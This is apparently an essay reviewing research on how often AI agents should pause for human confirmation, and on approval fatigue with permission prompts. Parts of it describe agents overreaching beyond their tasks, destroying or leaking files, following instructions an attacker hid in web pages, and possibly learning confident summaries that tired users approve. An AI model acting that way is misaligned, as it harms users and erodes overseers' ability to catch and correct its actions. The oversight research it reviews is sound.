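People may prefer midway checks partly because they are relieved to hear something from the agent. In the end-only trials, participants saw a loading symbol until the task was over. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to that kind of silence in *What Are You Doing?*. Their 45 participants, all from an automotive company, used a voice assistant in a mock-up of a car. A typical request was to navigate to an address that a contact had emailed, stopping to charge if the battery ran low.

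In one version, the assistant acknowledged the request and then said nothing until it had the result. In the other, it announced its planned steps and intermediate results about every five seconds. In both versions, tasks had three or six steps and took 26 or 45 seconds. Participants did half the tasks while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

Participants rated the assistant as much faster when it gave updates, although it wasn't. The effect size was 1.01, so the average difference was about as large as the standard deviation of the differences between individuals. User experience (0.54) and trust (0.38) improved less. Task load fell slightly (0.26), even though participants listened to the assistant more often.

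The participants in the car only received updates, so they had nothing to approve or correct, and the assistant followed a script. The study therefore can't show whether updates help people catch mistakes, or whether the assistant deserved the extra trust. But it suggests that Zhou and colleagues' participants may have liked midway checks partly because they learned from each one how the task was going. An experiment would need a third format, with updates but no questions, to separate the effect of this information from the effect of being asked to confirm. If updates account for most of the preference, a designer could satisfy users without stopping the agent.

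In interviews, Kirmayr and colleagues' participants said they wanted detailed updates at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable, but wanted the detail back for new, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. The tasks took under a minute, though, and updates every five seconds would be too frequent for a task lasting an hour.

Watching an agent continuously also has drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines manipulative interfaces and how well people supervise agents that run into them. Participants supervised through a split screen that showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. This increased their mental load and narrowed their attention, so they noticed fewer of the manipulative designs. The finding is a reason to prefer scheduled stops to constant watching, but it doesn't indicate how many stops to schedule.

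Reports from everyday use are less favourable to midway questions. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyses posts by people who use OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Users who described its work as useful had either set limits before the run or reviewed the outcome afterwards. They complained when the agent asked about a step they had already approved or asked somewhere they couldn't answer, but not about approval requests in general. One user liked an interface that showed the agent's actions as they happened, which allowed monitoring without interruption. The posts can't show how the same people would have fared with scheduled checks, but they suggest that a badly delivered check can be worse than none.

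The closest other comparison of review schedules, by Luo and Ding, used language models as reviewers, so it doesn't measure how much time a person would save.

### How much checking a more reliable agent needs

For a 12-step task with the image-editing timings, one check after step 6 adds 10 seconds to a run with no mistakes. In a run with one mistake, equally likely to be in any step, the check saves an average of 29 seconds. It therefore saves time overall only if more than about a quarter of runs contain a mistake, which means an error rate of about 2.4% per step. Zhou and colleagues assumed error rates between 7% and 12.5%.

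Current agents do much better than that on short computer tasks. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports that a system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a 93.5% success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of desktop tasks. Agents take about 30 steps on such tasks.

Success rates are lower on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. In June 2026 the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, and almost none of the longest. By October, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had reached 35.19% with Claude Opus 5 by letting the agent combine code, screenshots and the structured descriptions of on-screen controls that screen readers use (*Hybrid Computer Use*, 2026).

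The computer, phone and web tasks in *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) fall in between. They take people about 68 steps on average. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of them, and people completed 77.3%.

The next table shows the error rates these success rates would imply if each failure came from a single uncorrected mistake and every step were equally risky. The last column shows the results of the square-root shortcut with the image-editing timings.

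| Kind of task | Typical length | Success rate | Implied error rate per step | Best interval between checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short desktop tasks | 30 steps | 93.5% | 0.2% | 26 steps |
| Tasks across several platforms | 68 steps | 68.5% | 0.6% | 17 steps |
| Long professional tasks | 318 steps | 35.2% | 0.3% | 22 steps |

These estimates are rough because the 68-step count is for a person and the 318-step count is for an older model than the one with the 35.2% success rate. Still, the implied error rates are at most a tenth of those in the experiment.

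For short tasks, the best interval between checks is nearly as long as the task, and a midway check would take more time than it saved. A 12-step booking would need only a final correctness check at any of these error rates, plus the permission checks before payments. The 13.54% saving is therefore a poor estimate of what users of a current agent would save on tasks like those in the experiment.

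The time argument is still strong for long tasks. At 10 seconds per step, a mistake at the start of a 318-step run means repeating about 53 minutes of work if the user finds it only at the end. The shortcut would put about 15 checks in such a run, but far fewer might be enough, because the formula assumes that a mistake spoils everything after it. Agents in *Hybrid Computer Use* earned about 72% of the points on the long tasks while fully completing only about a third of them, so many failed runs must contain a lot of good work. If each mistake affected only its own step, the best interval between checks would rise to about 45 steps, which means seven checks in the run.

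How much those checks would help depends on the kind of mistake. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents in long tasks forget constraints from the instructions, miss messages that arrive while they are working, and guess when they should ask. A user who sees a tidy, half-finished expense claim may not notice that the agent missed an email. Some failures may also be beyond the agent's ability, so it would fail again on a second attempt. An early check could still let the user take over before the agent has spent an hour on the task.

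Reliability also varies too much for one checkpoint schedule to suit every agent. Shen and colleagues measured a best success rate of 41.7% on iPhone tasks, although the leading models did better than people on Linux. On 14 scientific-software tasks from *OSWorld-Science* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 passed all of them, GPT-6 Astra passed 12 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 passed 4. With so few tasks, the gap between the top two could easily be chance, but the gap between 14 and 4 is unlikely to be. A designer who changes the model or platform should therefore measure the error rate again before reusing a schedule.

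These estimates also don't replace a test with people. The longest task in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had 16 steps. A person who has to review 20 or 40 steps at once will probably need more than 10 seconds to confirm them, which would push the checks even further apart.

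## How completion time trades against the number of interruptions

The fastest schedule can interrupt the user more often than a slightly slower one. In the twelve-step example with the image-editing timings, three checks give the lowest average time, but two checks take only 4.5 seconds longer. A user who would accept a five-second delay to avoid an interruption should prefer two checks.

How much of the user's time an interruption takes depends mainly on what they are doing when it arrives. Someone who is watching the agent loses only the seconds spent checking, while someone who has gone back to writing a report also has to recall what they asked the agent to do and then find their place in the report again.

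An agent can easily spend longer waiting for an answer than doing the task. Suppose the agent booking the trip needs 10 seconds per step, or two minutes in all. It stops after step 5 to ask about the flight, and the user takes five minutes to notice. The booking now takes more than seven minutes. Such delays are ordinary. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer activity of 27 office workers for two weeks and found that they took an average of five minutes to switch to their email program after an alert.

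### Adding a penalty for each interruption

The simplest way to include these losses is to add a penalty $h$ to the confirmation time $c$ in the square-root shortcut derived earlier:

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{2(c+h)}{e\,(d+r)}}$$

With the image-editing values, a penalty of 60 seconds raises the best interval from about 4 steps to the square root of 140/1.17, or about 11 steps. The penalty makes the time counted for each check seven times as large, but the interval grows only by a factor of the square root of seven, about 2.6.

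The shortcut is rough for an interval of 11 steps because it assumes that mistakes are rare. It puts the chance of a mistake at 99%, but the true figure is about 65%. The errors in the formula partly cancel, so the full recurrence gives a similar interval of 10 steps for a long task. The results differ more with a five-minute penalty, where the shortcut gives 23 steps and the recurrence gives 18.

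The next table shows the average time spent on checks and repairs in the twelve-step task, with and without the penalty. These averages are for an agent that keeps the same checkpoints after a correction, so the best time is 80 seconds instead of the 78 that the solver achieves by choosing checkpoints again after each correction.

| Planned checks, including the final one | User watching | 60 seconds lost per interruption |
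|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 s | 247 s |
| 2 | 84 s | 275 s |
| 3 | 80 s | 331 s |
| 4 | 82 s | 394 s |
| 6 | 95 s | 526 s |
| 12 | 147 s | 939 s |

(The user also has to confirm each correction, which adds about 1.2 interruptions per run under every schedule.)

For a user who is watching, completion time follows a U-shaped curve that is nearly flat between two and four checks, like the curves in Zhou and colleagues' simulations. With the interruption penalty included, every extra check increases the total. Even fairly small penalties change the best number of checks. Three are best if an interruption adds less than about 4.5 seconds, two are best up to about 32 seconds, and beyond that, asking only at the end is best.

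A midway check is even harder to justify with a more reliable agent. In a twelve-step run with one mistake, the check after step 6 that saved an average of 29 seconds now adds 70, so it loses time even when every run contains a mistake. Long tasks still have room for some checks. In the 318-step professional tasks discussed earlier, the same penalty lengthens the interval between checks from 22 steps to about 57, leaving five or six checks instead of about 15.

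The penalty can represent the user's lost time, the agent's idle time or both, but a designer shouldn't automatically weight them equally. If the agent is booking a trip for next month, an hour of idle time hardly affects the user, but a minute of lost concentration does. If the fare expires at noon, the idle hour may matter more than the lost minute.

The agent can also avoid some of the idle time. While the user checks its work, such as its choice of flight, the agent could search for hotels or take other steps that are easy to undo. If the user approves the flight, the agent has lost no time, and if not, it repeats a few more steps. When the agent needs permission to make a payment, however, it has to wait for the answer.

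### How long people take to get back to work

The 60-second penalty is an invented value, and measurements of the real cost range from a few seconds to many minutes.

The low figures come from the laboratory. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) had twelve people plan routes, edit documents and sort emails. At chosen moments, a window covered their work, and they had to read a news article and pick a title for it. The researchers had already estimated mental workload throughout these tasks from pupil size, so they could interrupt when it was lowest, when it was highest, or at random.

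People took 2.1 seconds to resume their task after an interruption at a low-workload moment, 6.7 seconds after one at a high-workload moment, and 5.7 seconds after one at a random moment. In document editing, the low-workload moment was after the last edit and before saving, and the high-workload moment was when the user had placed the cursor but not yet typed the change. People were also least annoyed by interruptions at low-workload moments, but with only twelve participants, that difference could be due to chance.

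Delays this short hardly affect the schedule. Adding 5.7 seconds to the confirmation time moves the best interval in the example from about four steps to about five. But the laboratory measure stops at the first useful keystroke or mouse movement, and participants were told to return to their task at once.

Iqbal and Horvitz found that people in real offices who switched to an email alert spent more than nine minutes on average in email and other programs before going back to any of the windows they had left. They then needed about 16 more minutes to get fully back into the suspended work. For instant messages, the figures were about 8 minutes and 11 to 12 minutes. After 27% of alerts, people were two hours into this recovery period and still had not resumed work in the window they had been using before the alert.

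These figures overstate the time lost to a question from an agent. People who switched to email often dealt with other messages there that they would have had to handle anyway. The study had no comparison group without alerts, and the averages include some very long absences. Still, the study shows that one alert can lead to a series of distractions. If an agent's question caused even ten minutes of the lost time, the shortcut would give only one midway check in the 318-step task.

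An agent might reduce the disruption by letting the user answer its question where it appears, without opening an inbox or another program. Iqbal and Horvitz also found that people returned sooner to windows that remained mostly visible. A small panel beside the user's document may therefore be better than a full-screen request, although they didn't test such a panel.

### Speed at the price of stress

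Time may also be the wrong measure of how interruptions affect people. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager and answer twelve emails under each of three conditions. In two conditions, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a short question.

Excluding the time spent on the questions, participants took 22.8 minutes without interruptions and 20.3 to 20.6 minutes with them. When interrupted, they made no more errors and were just as polite, though their emails were slightly shorter. The time did not differ significantly between questions about their current work and questions about something unrelated, such as the number of hot dogs for the company party.

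Participants worked faster when interrupted, but they also reported more stress, frustration, effort and time pressure. On a 20-point scale, average stress rose from 6.9 without interruptions to more than 9 with them, and frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. The researchers could not tell whether people would get used to this or whether their stress would keep rising, because each condition lasted only about 20 minutes.

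Other experiments have found that interruptions slow people down. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) cites one in which notifications made people take up to 27% longer on their current task and make up to twice as many errors. The effect on speed probably depends on the work and on whether people can predict the interruptions. The evidence that interruptions are unpleasant is more consistent.

A checkpoint schedule might interrupt people about as often as Mark and colleagues' experiment did. With the 60-second penalty, the agent stops every 11 steps, which is about every two minutes at 10 seconds per step. Even that schedule could therefore be stressful for someone doing other work. Without the penalty, the agent would interrupt them every 40 seconds.

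### Waiting for a break, or collecting questions

The laboratory results suggest that an agent should sometimes wait briefly before asking a question. In Iqbal and Bailey's 2005 study, the good and bad moments to interrupt were only a few seconds apart on average. Waiting that long delays the agent by less than one step of work.

*Oasis* describes a system that does this for notifications on a desktop computer. It monitors the user's activity for small, medium and large natural breaks. For a programmer, a small break might come between editing code and testing it, a medium one between two files of the same project, and a large one when they leave programming to choose music. In earlier experiments, the same researchers had found that interruptions were less disruptive at larger breaks.

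Iqbal and Bailey (2008) tested the system on users and found that they were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications were held until a break than when they were delivered immediately. The best size of break depended on how relevant the message was. The software detected breaks reasonably well but distinguished their sizes poorly.

The breaks that matter here are those in the user's work, and they may not coincide with breaks in the agent's. When an agent has just selected a flight, it is at a sensible point for a correctness check, but the user may be in the middle of a sentence. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people finished paragraphs at a much higher rate than usual in the seconds before they switched to an alert, which suggests that they try to reach a stopping point first. An unobtrusive notification that stays at the edge of the screen lets them do this without the need for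 software that monitors their work.

Waiting for a large break is riskier, since one may not come for half an hour. That is acceptable if the agent has other work to do in the meantime, but it is a poor choice if the whole task depends on the answer, and worse if the agent has found an offer that is about to expire.

Asking several questions at once saves more time when the penalty for each interruption is high. Three separate questions at 70 seconds each take 210 seconds of the user's time, while one interruption with three 10-second checks takes 90. In the trip example, the agent could choose both the flight and the hotel before asking about either. If it had the wrong date, it would have to repeat five steps instead of three, which takes 20 seconds longer, but it would avoid one interruption every time. Because the agent holds the first question until the last is ready, batching works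 best when later steps don't depend on earlier answers.

### Putting a cap on optional questions

A designer can also limit the number of interruptions directly. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested such a limit, which they call an interruption budget, on eight language models. The agents handled retail, airline and telecom support and helped customers shop online. Another language model played the customer and revealed most preferences only when asked.

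Each agent could ask one, two or three optional questions per task, or an unlimited number. Once an agent reached its limit, the system told it to continue with the information it had and make reasonable choices. Requests that company policy required, such as identity checks and confirmations, did not count towards the limit.

To measure the burden on the customer, Zhang and colleagues went beyond counting questions. Their user-attention cost is

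$$A = \sum_q \left[1 + \left(1-\frac{s_q}{20}\right) + \left(1-\frac{v_q}{10}\right)\right]$$

where the sum runs over the optional questions, $s_q$ is a readability score from 0 to 20 and $v_q$ is a score from 0 to 10 for how much the question was worth asking. A language model gives both scores. A question is worth asking if the agent needs the answer, has not already received it, can't look it up, and can expect the user to know it. Every question therefore costs between 1 and 3 units. One that scores 16 for readability and 8 for value costs 1.4.

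| Optional questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward kept | Benefit of asking kept | Cost saved if required requests count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% | 38% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% | 27% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% | 17% |

All the percentages compare the capped agents with the same agents asking freely. Task reward is the benchmark's score for getting the task right. The third column makes the caps look better than they are, because agents that asked no optional questions still earned about 72% of the reward. The fourth column shows only the improvement over those agents, and a one-question cap loses half of that improvement.

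The last column adds one unit for each required request. Without a cap, agents averaged 2.8 optional questions and 3.4 required requests per conversation, so more than half of the interruptions were required requests, which a limit on optional questions does not reduce.

Questions after the third yielded only 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, on a 100-point scale, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions. The schedule for correctness checks shows the same kind of diminishing return. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%, so a firm limit seems necessary.

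The best limit varied with the task and the model. In online shopping, agents limited to one question kept 93% of the benefit of asking, partly because they could ask about several preferences in one message. In retail support, they kept only 35%. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points over not asking, while the much older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. An agent that asks good questions should therefore get a higher limit, even though it may not use it.

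Zhang and colleagues checked the attention cost measure against human judgement by having two annotators compare pairs of conversations. In the 60 pairs with equal numbers of questions, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of the answers that expressed a preference. Nearly all of this agreement came from the value score. The word count of the questions predicted the annotators' choices little better than chance, so pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones. However, the annotators only read the conversations and had no work of their own to return to.

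The researchers also tried to remove low-value questions before they reached the customer. The agent kept a word-for-word record of the customer's answers and a summary of what it had found with its tools. Before each optional question, a second call to the same model checked this memory and approved, rewrote or blocked the question. This review cut attention cost by a further 13% at the same limits, with a small loss of reward. It removed 20% of the low-value questions and 5% of the high-value ones. Without the memory, it removed both kinds at about the same rate.

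The reviewer also sometimes blocked useful questions. In the shopping tasks, it treated the list of sizes on a product page as an answer to which size the customer wanted. Agents with the reviewer discovered 23% of customers' hidden requirements, compared with 28% for capped agents without it. Even agents without a cap discovered only 31%, so they asked too little about what mattered, and asking fewer questions was not in itself an improvement in these tasks.

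The study is better evidence for limiting optional questions than for limiting checkpoints. Without a cap, 76% of the optional questions were requests for clarification and only 5% were requests for confirmation. The simulated customers also don't lose concentration or take five minutes to reply, and the cost formula weights a question the same whether the user is waiting for it or busy with something else.

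It still makes sense to exempt permission checks from the limit, as required requests are. If permission checks counted, an agent that had used its last question on hotel preferences would have to either abandon the booking or pay for the flight without asking.

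## How repeated approval requests wear down attention

A permission check protects the user only if they notice that something is wrong with the request. Approval fatigue makes this less likely. When nearly every request is harmless, people get into the habit of approving and stop reading closely, so they approve a dangerous request just as quickly if it looks like the others.

Suppose the agent booking the trip asks before every step. The user approves the calendar lookup, the flight search and five other harmless actions, and would have approved all seven even after reading the requests more closely. Before step 8, the agent asks to enter the traveller's details on a booking page. If the page belongs to a fraudster instead of the airline, the only visible difference may be a few letters in the web address.

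The habit of approving requests without reading them is hard to break because dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a user answers 50 a day, they see a dangerous one about once every 20 working days. The rest of the time, approving without reading gives the same result as reading first, and it's faster.

Let $p$ be the probability that a request is dangerous, $L$ the loss if the action goes ahead, and $q$ the probability that the user refuses a dangerous request. On average, each check prevents a loss of

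$$p \cdot q \cdot L$$

so the protection is proportional to the chance that the user notices the danger. Suppose a dangerous action would destroy 40 hours of work, and $p$ is 1 in 1,000. With a user who always notices, each check saves 144 seconds on average. That is about twice the 70 seconds it takes, counting 10 seconds to answer and the 60-second interruption penalty used earlier. With a user who notices 14% of dangerous requests, it saves about 20 seconds and is no longer worth the interruption.

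### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

The 14% is close to a measured value. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

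The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also counted how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers were so inattentive that they added very little as a second line of defence. Requiring approval from both the tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed and about 15% of those it blocked, which suggests that the same commands were hard for both.

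The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the study in the article announcing the reviewer as the new default. It also chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and a different selection could have changed both rates. Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions where Claude had gone beyond what employees wanted. The post also calls the reviewer "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully. The 13.6% is therefore a fair comparison only for users about as attentive as the testers.

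The testers also had less to lose than someone working on their own project. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 82% were more willing to grant them in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have noticed the command and approved it because they assumed it couldn't hurt anything. But people who know someone is evaluating them have a reason to be more careful than usual, so it is hard to tell whether the study overstates or understates how careful users normally are.

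The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. People who approve without reading get through more prompts in an hour, so the group with 50 or more prompts may have contained more of them from the start. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but this difference between the groups may explain part of it. Anthropic's article also doesn't give the size of either group.

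Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic reviewer. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Still, the result suggests that people also approve dangerous actions outside artificial tests.

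In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour, but he objects to the alternative because auto mode's reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the reviewer stops attacks hidden in the content an agent reads, such as project instructions that tell the agent to download files with a tool that steals data. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

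Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% refusal rate if the review consists of ordinary permission prompts. It makes more sense if people do a few deliberate reviews and expect to find problems.

### Why fewer requests are not enough

The testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 prompts. Even if fatigue caused the whole 12-percentage-point increase, they would still let through about 83% however few prompts the agent showed in a session.

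Asking less often should still help. Suppose one agent asks about every action, and its user refuses 5% of the dangerous ones. A second agent asks seldom enough that its user refuses 17% of the dangerous actions it asks about. If the second agent asks about at least 30% of all dangerous actions, its user will stop more of them than the first user does, because 17% of 30% is about 5%.

That is a low standard, however, since even a perfect choice of requests would stop only 17%. To do much better, the designer also has to make each request easier to judge, for example by showing both the text of a command and what it would do.

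The early rate may itself partly reflect fatigue, because professional testers have probably answered many such prompts in other work. Someone who had seen only a few requests in the past month might notice more than 17% of the dangerous ones. The study can't show how much more, because it measured attention only within one session.

### Approving nearly everything, or switching the prompts off

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's August article, and 93% according to its March post. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because if only 3% of requests deserve refusal, a careful user will also approve 97% of them. Users reject the agent's plans much more often than its permission requests, so they don't approve everything it shows them.

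In the tester study, participants approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Ordinary users approve 97% of requests, nearly all of them presumably safe. If the two groups behave alike, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only about 11%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a record of approvals is poor evidence that anyone checked the actions.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost any code, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. In all, 62% of users had switched the prompts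 off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

The 62% combines stopping the prompts for one harmless command, which leaves the others in place, with switching off all prompts. Switching them all off removes every permission check, including those before irreversible steps, though this can be sensible if the agent runs on a computer with nothing valuable on it.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information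 to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved files or secrets that the user could not fully recover. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but too late to prevent it.

These counts show that fatigue can cause harm even without a careless click, by leading people to turn the prompts off. They can't show how often prompts work, because someone who refuses a dangerous command in time has little reason to report it. They also don't show how often people carelessly approve a request they could have understood, because Zhong and colleagues had no category for that.

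When a prompt shows only the command text, even an attentive user may be unable to tell what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for rebuilding a program. In one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code, because a file elsewhere in the project determines what the command does.

### How practitioners describe their own attention

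In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 47.7% of those who answered the questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Respondents could choose more than one answer. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking similar.

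These figures probably overstate how attentive people are. If nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read the prompts carefully and recognised a clearly dangerous command, the refusal rate would have been far above 13.6%. The two groups were different, and some people may read a command without understanding it, but self-reports of careful reading are still a weak reason to trust a checkpoint.

Practitioners examine some requests more closely than others. About 77% said they do so when an agent asks to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. This gives reason to hope that people will examine a consequential request if it stands out. The fraudulent booking page in the trip example would not get this extra attention, because the user expects to enter their details at that point.

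Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some products stop showing certain requests based on the user's past decisions. If a tired user clicks "approve" 30 times just to finish their work, such a product would treat the action as needing no permission.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance.

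Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many prompts they get. The survey relied on self-reports and measured everything at one time, so it can't show that warnings make people careless. But it suggests that telling users to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

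For four of the seven kinds of action, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changed code were less likely to approve the action without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparison gives people something concrete to check.

### Habituation over months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over a longer period in code review, a related task in which a person decides whether to accept finished work. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 by 400 GitHub users, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents.

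The reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% stayed the same.

The trend could mean that reviewers grew careless or that agents wrote better code. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues looked at other changes in the same projects. They found that the size of the code changes stayed about the same, and that approval rates for code written by people fell. Reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to write fewer comments, which the researchers take as a sign of habituation. But all of this could also happen if the agents' code improved, because good code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Counting the faults in the approved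 code would help settle the matter, but the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

Older research on computer security warnings found a similar decline. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which people paid less attention to warnings after repeated exposure, and others in which the way a browser warning was presented changed how people responded. Agent designers can therefore change how approval requests are presented as well as how many there are.

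### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approval fatigue is more than tiredness, which a break would cure, and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that the user has to do their own work while supervising an agent that produces more plans, actions and explanations than the user can read. Routine approvals encourage fast, automatic judgement, and people don't easily switch to slow analysis when an unusual request appears. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep the user's skills in practice, so the user becomes less able to recognise a mistake even when they look for one. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when they have to step in.

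Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents to treat approvals as a sign of success, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Tired users would approve requests with such summaries more often, and the next round of training would reinforce that style.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts on the user's approval. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that a user needs attention and knowledge to use an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can make a bad action look reasonable.

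The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a language model. Neither the tester study nor the code-review data measured whether people lost the ability to judge an action or just stopped trying. The difference matters because fewer, clearer requests can help someone who has stopped reading, but not someone who no longer understands the work. For skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI. For fatigue, they suggest enforced breaks and rotating who supervises.

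Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring attention directly. They suggest that an organisation could track whether people spend less time on each review or disagree with the agent less often as they tire, citing a 2017 study by Ancker and others of repeated alerts in clinical decision-support software. An organisation could also plant known errors and see who catches them, which is essentially what Anthropic did with its testers. Both methods are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

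Planted errors also work better for measuring a team than an individual. To tell with reasonable confidence whether one person notices 17% of dangerous requests or only 5%, an employer would need to plant about 50, each adding to the prompts that person has to answer.

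## Sorting steps by what happens if they are wrong

Since people read only some confirmation requests carefully, an agent should save them for steps where a mistake would do serious harm. To find those steps, a designer can compare the loss that a request would prevent with the drawbacks of asking, including good actions that users refuse by mistake.

### When asking is worth the cost

An agent should ask for permission when

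$$p \cdot q \cdot L > c + (1-p) \cdot f \cdot B$$

The left side is the average loss that the question prevents. As before, $L$ is the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead, and $q$ is the probability that the user refuses such an action when asked. The probability $p$ now covers any action the user doesn't want. The agent may have made a mistake, such as picking the wrong date, or overreached by doing something the task never called for. It may also be following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls such attacks the main new threat to browser agents.

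The right side is the loss from asking. The first term, $c$, covers the user's time, the interruption and any harm from the delay. The second term covers refusals of good actions, where $f$ is the probability of such a refusal and $B$ is the resulting loss.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that answering a confirmation request takes 30 seconds of a user's time, which costs about 33 cents at 40 dollars an hour. The agent wants to make an edit that is easy to reverse. There is a 2% chance that the user doesn't want it, the loss would be 1 dollar, and the user would catch half of such mistakes if asked. Asking would save an average of 1 cent and cost 33 cents, so the agent should make the edit without asking.

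For a 2,000-dollar transfer with a 0.5% chance of error, the same user's check saves 5 dollars, or 15 times what it costs. If the catch rate falls to 5%, about the rate among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, the check saves only 50 cents.

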